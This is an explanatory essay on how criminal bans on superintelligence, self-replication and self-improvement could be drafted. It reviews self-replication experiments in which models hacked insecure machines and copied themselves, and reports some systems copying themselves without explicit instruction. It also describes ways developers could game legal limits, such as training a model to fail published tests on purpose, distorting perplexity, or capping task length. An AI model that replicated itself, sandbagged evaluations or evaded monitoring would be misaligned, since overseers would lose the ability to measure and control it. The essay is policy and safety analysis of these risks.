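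The introduced bill falls between the two because it uses "exceed" instead of "match" and "most" instead of "every". Under that wording, the case against Fable 5.2 could go either way. A jury might well convict if it compared the model with a typical adult on exam-like tasks, but would probably acquit if it compared the model with working professionals doing whole jobs. The burden of proof favours Anthropic, but no lawyer could have promised the company an acquittal before it trained the model.

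### Powers that nobody has used

A power-based definition avoids most of these arguments about comparison. The American version refers to "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The British draft covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage" to national security because of its capabilities to neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services or the police, or to render them ineffective.

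The LessWrong essay objects that a ban defined by its final outcome comes too late, because regulation has to act before the harm. The two bills avoid this problem by using words like "can" and "capabilities", which mean that a developer could commit the offence before anyone was hurt. It would still be hard to prove that a model had the banned capability, because a laboratory can't test whether a model could overthrow a real government the way it can test-fire a gun at a target.

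Prosecutors would have to rely on indirect evidence. They could stage an exercise on a copy of a police or military network, but the defence would reply that real officers would have noticed and pulled out the cables. They could prove hacking, persuasion and money-making separately and ask the jury to infer the rest, though having each skill doesn't prove that a system could combine them to that effect. Or they could cite past incidents. Gizmodo reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their own systems had committed similar hacks. But breaking into a company's servers falls far short of disabling an army, and scores in physics and general knowledge are poor evidence of the ability to do either. On the results described here, the power-based case against Fable 5.2 would almost certainly fail.

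A model's power also depends on the defences it faces. A model that could circumvent police defences last year may be unable to do so once they improve. A lawful model could come to meet the definition of superintelligence, with no change to its weights, if the police closed their cybercrime unit.

Whether the British definition covers a narrow but powerful hacking tool depends on a few small words. An ordinary computer worm would fall outside it, because its makers specify its behaviour in advance. An AI agent that could break into networks and do nothing else would be an "AI system", and the prosecutor would then rely on "circumvent", the mildest of the definition's five verbs. If the agent could evade police investigators and shut down the power grid, it could arguably cause serious damage because of its ability to circumvent the police. The defence would answer that the hacking caused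 the damage and that evading the police was incidental. That is a decent argument, but a judge could accept either one.

The draft's definition of superintelligence also does not require the system to act alone, so a tool that needed a crew of skilled hackers might still qualify. By contrast, the draft counts precursor skills, which include cyberattack, only if the system can exercise them "independently", without meaningful human direction. Adding "independently" to the definition of superintelligence would exclude many narrow tools, but it would give their makers little extra legal protection, because clause 7 treats work designed to bring about a material improvement in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, and the maximum sentence is the same.

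The American test is harder to meet. Ganglani thinks a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably meet it. But the reported wording is "plan and execute", and someone would still have to make and release the pathogen. Unless the model could arrange that itself, the defence would have the stronger argument.

### Leaving the boundary to experts

Defenders of verbal definitions can reply that criminal courts regularly handle blurred boundaries. Juries hear expert testimony from psychiatrists before deciding whether a defendant was insane, and from other surgeons before deciding whether a surgeon's mistakes were bad enough to be a crime.

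Clause 13 of ControlAI's draft takes this approach. An improvement in a precursor skill is "material" if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase, based on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Ministers may prescribe test methods and thresholds that count as evidence, but not as conclusive evidence. The limit to evidence available at the time gives developers some protection from hindsight. The draft's definition of superintelligence has no equivalent provision.

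Expert judgement works best where the experts mostly agree. The draft refers to "a person with relevant expertise" but does not say what happens when two such people disagree, as they surely would about Fable 5.2. In a criminal trial, serious disagreement between qualified witnesses often leaves a reasonable doubt. A ban based on expert opinion would therefore tend to apply only to systems about which few experts had doubts, and its supporters want to stop development well before that point.

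Legal scholars have not agreed on a term that drafters could use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews the competing terms for the "advanced AI" that policy should target, to help people choose which to keep. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, a chapter for a book on law and superintelligence, Chesterman (2026) finds that neither practical nor moral reasons yet justify treating such systems as legal persons. On that view, the defendant in a superintelligence trial would be a company or a human being rather than the system itself.

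Congress could instead let the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence decide where the boundary lies. American courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* noted that this deference was especially strong on technical questions in fast-changing fields. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024, so judges would decide for themselves what "most domains" means unless Congress expressly gave the department power to define it. The British draft would have a minister describe precursor skills in regulations, but it does not do the same for superintelligence.

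The LessWrong essay proposes dropping the general term and banning specific capabilities, much as nuclear agreements refer to kilograms of plutonium. Its illustrative examples include autonomous replication and systematic deception. A commenter replies that the assault weapons ban was also specific, but that many of the features it listed were cosmetic and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

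## Are self-replication and self-improvement easier to define?

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 put self-replication and self-improvement in a single red line, but they raise different drafting problems. An expert can check whether a second copy of a model is running on a machine, so a court could probably decide whether a model had copied itself. Self-improvement has several meanings, some of which cover things developers already do.

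### The stages of self-replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the code around them and the software needed to run them. Copying the weights is often easier than running them, which requires a computer with enough memory to load them and the money to pay for it.

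The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built its RepliBench benchmark around four stages of self-replication: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, running the copy, and keeping it running. Anyone with internet access, including the model itself, can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. Claude and GPT models would have to steal theirs from company servers. If a company published those weights, a model that could not replicate might become able to without being changed.

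The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get a copy running and keep access to the machine. All the tasks are simplified, and the institute thought models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

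RepliBench tests each stage separately, which makes the scores hard to turn into a verdict on the whole ability. If a model succeeded at each of the four stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

of attempts. But a model can try more than once, and in 20 attempts it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A law against models that "can" copy themselves would have to specify how many attempts count. The way testers report scores can hide this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but under a rule that counted one success in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance on each attempt would reach 50% under that rule.

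### The Fudan experiment

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI models could replicate themselves. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, each with scaffolding that let it plan and type commands. They told each system to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate, working copy. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10.

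The researchers chose open-weight models because a "copy" of OpenAI's o1 would have stopped working if OpenAI switched off its servers. Some failures were basic. In three trials, Llama did not work out how to replicate, for instance because it failed to start a model for the copy to run on. In another, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault.

The main objection is that the researchers had already done most of the work. The weights and code were in the folder where the system started, and the machine had enough chips to run two copies. The system did not have to find a computer, pay for it or break into it, or keep the copy hidden from anyone. On RepliBench's division of the task, the experiment tested little more than the third stage. (An earlier version used two machines on a local network and also worked, so the copying did not depend on having only one machine.)

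Pan and colleagues replied in part by testing more systems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. Some of these had only 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and can run on a personal computer. This answers the suspicion that the first result was a fluke, but does not show that the systems could find their own machines.

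### The results of 2026

In a May 2026 experiment, models also had to break into the machine that would host the copy. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave them a single prompt to gain access to another machine and set up a working copy there. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, did this with its own weights in 16 of 48 runs (33%). In one test, its copies made further copies on three machines in a row, without human intervention after the first prompt.

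Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. These two were copying a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Earlier versions of Opus succeeded less often, with 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 16% for Opus 4.5, released that November. The target machines were deliberately insecure, and real networks often have stronger protections, as Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) pointed out.

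In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether this could happen outside data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to manage the whole process by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at the same rate.

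The strongest open-weight model in the experiment, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did complete the process. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the model reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Nolan also quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, who objected that the researchers launched the programs, told them to spread and left the target machines without a login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. This is a good objection to the forecast about household devices, some of which have passwords. But a model that anyone can download still completed every step once the researchers had removed the defences.

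### What "autonomous" requires

People helped in all of these experiments, so whether any model replicated "autonomously" depends on which kinds of help a law would disregard.

| Experiment | What people provided | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Instruction, weights, code and a machine | 9 of 10 trials |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Instruction, weights and an insecure target | 81% copying another model, 33% copying itself |
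| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Instruction and a network with no logins | All eight machines in 4 of 5 trials |

In each case people told the model to make copies. The Beijing red line exempts copying with human approval and help, so a defence lawyer could argue that the instruction was approval. But the red line concerns ability, and a model that can copy itself when told to has the same ability when nobody tells it. The instruction bears only on whether the model is inclined to copy itself, and the evidence on that is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no sign of models trying to replicate spontaneously, whereas Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that some systems copied themselves out without explicit instructions.

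The "independently" test in clause 5 of ControlAI's draft would work here too. The Fudan systems would count as independent despite receiving a one-line instruction, because they planned and carried out the steps themselves. The clause does not list self-replication among its precursor skills, but it lists breaking into computers and obtaining money, which cover much of the second stage. The Home Secretary could add self-replication by regulations, with Parliament's approval.

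"Self" is harder to define than "autonomous". Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score in the May experiment, was copying Qwen rather than itself, so a ban on systems that copy themselves would not cover what it did. A drafter could instead ban systems that can set up any AI model on another machine, but that would also cover every coding assistant able to install a model on a company's server, which is a routine job for a software engineer.

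A drafter would also have to decide how to count refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and Air and colleagues excluded those runs from its success rate. Its 12 successes are 33% of the runs it attempted but only 15% of all runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for a capability ban, because anyone who holds a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing. If only the developer can retrain the model, the lower figure better reflects what a customer could do with it.

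### Would a ban cover models already released?

If the law counted success on a prepared machine as self-replication, it would cover Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which their developers released in 2024, and the 14-billion-parameter models in the Fudan follow-up. Regulators could not recall these models. If a ban on possession like the one in the American bill extended to self-replication, it would criminalize people who had downloaded a popular model years earlier.

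If the law required success in real conditions, against defended machines and for long enough to matter, none of these experiments would prove that any model had the banned capability. Prosecutors could hardly run that test themselves, because it would mean releasing a self-copying program onto other people's computers. A legislature could exempt models released before a certain date, but small models are improving so fast that many new ones would soon be illegal while older models with the same ability stayed legal.

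Companies have been giving self-replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Companies have a commercial reason to drop a threshold that their products are about to cross, but free models had crossed this one in 2024, so it was also a poor guide to which new models were dangerous.

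### Three meanings of self-improvement

In its most literal sense, self-improvement means a system altering its own weights. The American precursor that Roll Call describes as modifying its own functions comes close to this definition. Developers usually freeze a chatbot's weights before release, so most people never use a chatbot that alters its own. But a spam filter that retrains itself whenever a user marks a message as junk does modify its own functions, and an AI agent that rewrites its own scaffolding arguably does too. The spam filter is harmless because of what it can learn, which the phrase "modifying its own functions" doesn't specify.

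Self-improvement can also mean an AI system helping to build a better successor, by writing code, producing training data or grading another model's answers, while staying the same itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI already automates a large amount of research inside leading laboratories. A law banning self-improvement in this sense would therefore ban the way these companies work now.

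What alarms people most is a loop that speeds up, in which each generation of AI makes the next one faster than the last. This is the usual meaning of recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

12 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) months

With r = 0.8, the first four doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, about 35 in all, and progress speeds up. With r = 1.1, they take about 56 months, and progress slows down even if AI does all the research, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder or there aren't enough chips to run the experiments. So automated research does not guarantee a runaway loop. A court could not tell which process was under way by examining a single model, because r can only be measured across several generations.

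Representative Casar's proposed "Ban RSI" bill would have to specify one of these meanings. Banning the accelerating loop would come closest to addressing what the bill's supporters fear, but prosecutors probably couldn't prove a violation until the loop was under way. A ban on AI helping to build AI could apply earlier, but it would cover far more work.

### Clause 6 and "material autonomy"

ControlAI's British draft takes the second course and narrows it with a test of human control. Clause 6 creates a category of "ASI precursor accelerants", research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. Ministers would have to include automated AI research and development in this category, defined as the aim of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent".

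The clause lists the kinds of work it has in mind. They include choosing hypotheses and designing experiments, building and testing AI systems, producing training data, designing reward mechanisms, running whole research workflows and developing specialised chips. A system doing any of this has material autonomy if it meets two conditions:

- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
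- A natural person has not specified or approved these in advance of each material stage.

Because both conditions must hold, human approval is enough to make the work lawful. An AI system may propose the entire research programme as long as a person signs off each stage before it starts. Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally pursue an accelerant, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, the same as for building a superintelligence. Clause 7 also treats such work as helping to develop superintelligence, for which a person can be convicted even if they were only reckless.

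This is better drafted than the bill's definition of superintelligence, because a company can check its own records before an experiment runs to see whether a person approved it. But the bill doesn't define "each material stage". A stage could be a single experiment, a week of work or a whole training run.

### A laboratory where AI chooses the experiments

TasteVal illustrates the work that clause 6 is about. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, separately from how well they write code. They gave each model a research problem, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and let it decide what to try. A second AI model, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

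Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and with the same AI coder, at least two on each of the eight problems, and the best human attempt on each became the standard. The score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing the best expert needed ÷ computing the model needed, to reach the same result

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it typically needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human attempt. The margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there are only eight problems and results differ greatly between them. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among the leading models, the score has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

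A laboratory might work this way every day, with people setting the goals and budget while AI chooses the experiments and writes the code. The AI clearly determines the designs and methods, so the first condition of clause 6 is met. Whether a person approved them in advance depends on the meaning of "stage". The laboratory would argue that each project is one stage and that a manager approved the project. But a prosecutor would have the stronger argument, because the manager approved only a goal, before the designs existed. Having an AI monitor check every proposed experiment before it ran, as TasteVal did, would not help the laboratory either, because the clause requires approval by a natural person.

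If people at the same laboratory chose the experiments and AI only wrote the code, the laboratory would probably be within the law. The AI would still make many small decisions that nobody approved, but most would be details of how to carry out a method that a person had specified.

The laboratory could also keep its AI in charge and hire someone to approve each experiment. If the AI proposed 200 experiments a day, one employee working eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Clause 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 as written would count an approval even if the employee didn't understand the experiment. Copying the phrase from clause 5 would fix this, though courts would then have to judge how much thought an approval needs.

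The TasteVal results suggest that approvals would tend to become a formality. If a model already picks experiments better than a good researcher does, the researcher has little reason to overrule it and can save time by agreeing. A careful reviewer could still help tell real improvements from luck. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much results varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and so was worse at making this distinction.

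The benchmark also leaves out a large part of research. People chose the problems, every problem came with a fast, reliable way to score answers, and one chip is a tiny fraction of what a frontier laboratory uses. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two older Claude models fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. None of the 540 AI-made solutions they classified contained a new invention, and neither did any of the human ones. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can run a narrow research project without approval at each step, but much weaker evidence that it can run a laboratory.

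### How companies define the same threshold

The largest developers have their own definitions of automated AI research, in voluntary policies that set out when they will strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic reaches the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

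OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same two ideas with different numbers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a lower threshold, at which a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024.

| Policy | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers, at a competitive cost | Twice the earlier rate |
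| OpenAI, April 2025 (upper threshold) | An AI research scientist of superhuman ability | A new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any Google team working on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Substantially faster than in the past |

A company whose progress had tripled in speed could be over Anthropic's threshold but under OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold has no figure. Based on the TasteVal figures, Opus 5.5 would easily meet Anthropic's cost condition, but to replace the whole research staff it would also have to decide which problems to work on.

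Even "twice" needs explaining. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Twice that rate means two such years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, but a juror might well double 9 and get 18. The February 2026 version was also ambiguous because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and the company had to clarify it within six weeks.

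The speed test also requires a guess about how fast progress would have been without AI. METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's policy refers to capabilities as a whole, so the estimate does not show that the test was met.

Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", even with full access to the model, the staff and the records. Subjective judgement is tolerable in a voluntary policy, where a mistake leads to too much or too little security. But these thresholds were not written for deciding criminal guilt, and a legislature that copied one into a criminal statute would be asking a jury to make a judgement that Anthropic finds difficult.

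### Banning the activity instead of the ability

A ban on the activity of self-improvement would be easier to enforce than a ban on the capability. Research inside a company leaves logs, budgets and messages, and Anthropic has promised to keep records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors demand such records and operate a company's systems, and it would protect employees who report offences. It would also require designated suppliers of computing power to record who their customers are and, where they know it, what the computing is for. A prosecutor could show that AI agents ran a month of experiments that nobody approved, and wouldn't have to prove how capable the agents were.

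Small operations would be much harder to find. Each TasteVal run needed only one chip, and automated AI research looks like any other computing job from the outside. A ban on the activity would also leave the capable model in existence, so a customer or a thief could use it for the banned work somewhere else.

Such a ban would also catch a lot of ordinary research. Engineers have long used software that tries thousands of settings for a model overnight and keeps the best ones. Engineers who fix the range of settings in advance have probably approved the method, but newer tools also redesign the model or choose the next experiment based on the results of the last. Developers use AI to write practice problems for other models and grade the answers, and chip designers use it to lay out circuits. Clause 6 lists all of these activities, and the ban could apply to any of them where the AI made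 design choices that nobody had approved.

Clause 6 also puts safety research at risk. A team that uses AI agents to search for weaknesses in a model, and to train them away, is automating AI research. So is an evaluator who tests whether a model can do research unaided, since the only direct test is to let it try. The clause exempts neither. The evaluator could argue that the aim was to measure autonomous research, not to enable it. That is a fair reading of the words, but weak protection against a life sentence. The clause also sets no minimum size, so a student who left an agent to improve a small image classifier over a weekend would have to argue that this brought superintelligence no closer. An exemption for registered tests and a minimum amount of computing power would deal with most of these cases, though the minimum would bring back some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

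An activity ban would do much less about self-replication. In Britain, someone who deliberately sends a self-copying model into other people's computers already commits a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, as they would with any other worm. Safety researchers worry about a model that copies itself when nobody intended it to. In that case, the only human conduct to punish is the earlier decision to build or release a model with that ability.

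## Could the law set a test score instead?

Setting a test score for AI in law would spare a court from deciding what "most domains" means. Britain made a similar change to its drink-driving law in 1967. Until then, a prosecutor had to show that alcohol had impaired the driver, often by asking a police doctor how the person had walked and talked. The Road Safety Act of that year set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and a laboratory result replaced most of the argument.

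The alcohol limit for drivers had several advantages besides being a number. In 1964, Robert Borkenstein and colleagues reported that the risk of a crash rose steeply with blood alcohol, after comparing drivers in crashes in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with other drivers on the same roads at similar times. Laboratories measure blood alcohol the same way for every driver. No one can find a way to get drunk without alcohol in their blood. Human bodies change so slowly that a limit chosen in 1967 still made sense decades later.

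AI researchers have several numbers to offer, but they designed them to track progress, not to convict anyone.

### Perplexity, OpenAI's candidate

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each successive token, or fragment, of text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. A model that split its probability equally among four tokens each time, one of them correct, would get the same score. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the average itself (1.39 here), which they call log-perplexity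 or loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew.

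OpenAI also published its own figures, which are listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). They measure how well the models predict computer code kept out of their training, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
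| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

A limit on loss is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can measure loss during pre-training and stop before reaching the limit. This is impossible with a test of the finished model.

A test score's link to danger is much weaker than alcohol's, which Borkenstein could measure by counting crashes. Pachocki expects something important to happen between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A legislature that set the limit at 0.70 would therefore be guessing which capabilities it had banned.

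### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The table combines comparisons from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index.

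| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

Any loss limit that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5, and a slightly looser one would have stopped only GPT-4.5, although o3 was the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A law with a perplexity limit would have captured almost none of the progress in those years, when models learned to reason through long problems.

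Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some real text a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable.

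An auditor would spot a missing letter, but a developer could be subtler. Suppose a model would score 0.70, and its developer trains it to treat tab characters, which make up one token in a hundred of the test code, as a one-in-a-billion event. Each tab then contributes ln(10⁹), or 20.7, and the average becomes

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.90

The model now scores about as low as GPT-4, but hardly anyone using it would mind the change, which is that it indents its code with spaces instead of tabs.

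Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities the company had hidden. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming the test. A company might have honest reasons for training a model to predict several tokens at once, or for changing how it divides text into tokens.

The way a company divides text into tokens has a large effect on its score. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), so its perplexity per token is lower. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 90 for each. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.90. If the other divides it into 130, its model scores 0.69 and breaks a limit that bars scores below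 0.70.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference was not hard. The law would also have to specify the test passage, because each company now measures loss on its own data (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared test set fairly easily.

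Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones helped cause some recent incidents. A perplexity limit could therefore make the models that complied with it more dangerous. Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

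Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit, on balance. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then catch up very quickly if someone lifted or broke the limit. But they think even a temporary delay is worth having, and that companies could amend the standard as loopholes appeared. This is a reasonable case for a voluntary agreement, but amending a criminal law to close a loophole does nothing about a developer who has already used it.

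### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A score for the finished model would at least count what reinforcement learning adds. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI bases on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In its simplest form, the relation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

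A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get about half the marks. A much weaker model gets almost none and a much stronger one almost all, so a benchmark measures a model well only if its difficulty is close to the model's capability. The calculation fits all the results together, so it can compare models that took different tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

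Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. If Congress set a limit of 180, the leading models would reach it in about five months:

(180 − 174) / 14 × 12 ≈ 5

The margin of error can be as large as that gap. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range equals about half a year of progress at the current rate.

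A statute would also have to specify whose version of the index applied. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns that that version's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. In either version, new results can change the estimates for models already listed. A company could be within the limit when it finished training a model and over it a few months later, after someone else published a new test.

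The index covers a broad range of abilities but measures danger imprecisely. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number oversimplifies capability. A model that could design a pathogen and do nothing else would score very badly, because it would fail most of the tests. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to hack.

A legal limit would also reverse the usual incentive. Companies now want high scores, so benchmark designers guard against models that have seen the answers. Under a ban, a company would want a low score, and it could train a model to get published questions wrong while keeping the underlying knowledge. Ho and colleagues also disclose that Google DeepMind funded their work and that they collaborated with its researchers. That is unremarkable for a research tool but would be awkward for a test that decided whether Google's own models were legal.

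### METR's time horizon

The evaluator METR measures AI models in a unit that a juror can understand, human working time. It records or estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

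Suppose a legislature chose 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, as the limit. The time left would be

3.6 × log₂(100 / 27) ≈ 6.8 months

so public models would reach it in about June 2027. ControlAI's draft would come into force three months after Royal Assent. If Parliament passed a 100-hour limit on that timetable in March 2027, models might reach the limit just as the law took effect. Even if doubling slowed to seven months, the rate METR first reported in 2025, they would get there in just over a year.

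Of these measures, this is probably the closest to what the bills' supporters fear, since a system that cannot stick to a plan for a day is unlikely to overthrow a government. But progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to work that needs judgement, so a model could pass 100 hours on programming tasks and still be a poor strategist. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

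The result also depends on the list of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its list from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR considers the new list an improvement, and most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. But the change would have put GPT-5 over a legal limit of three hours, even though the model itself was the same.

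Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of work. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. Timing three professionals on each of 30 tasks of 100 hours would take 9,000 hours, or about four and a half years of one person's work. If the prosecution relied on estimates instead, the defence would ask how anyone knew a task took 100 hours and not 60.

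A developer could also easily stay under the limit by training the model to stop after a day's work and ask for permission to continue. The model would then fail every 100-hour task it had to finish alone, but a customer could restore the ability with a short program that always answered yes.

### A score against an educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score that compares AI directly with people. It covers ten broad mental abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from a psychological theory of human intelligence and include mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and several kinds of memory. A score of 100 means the system matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 just under 60.

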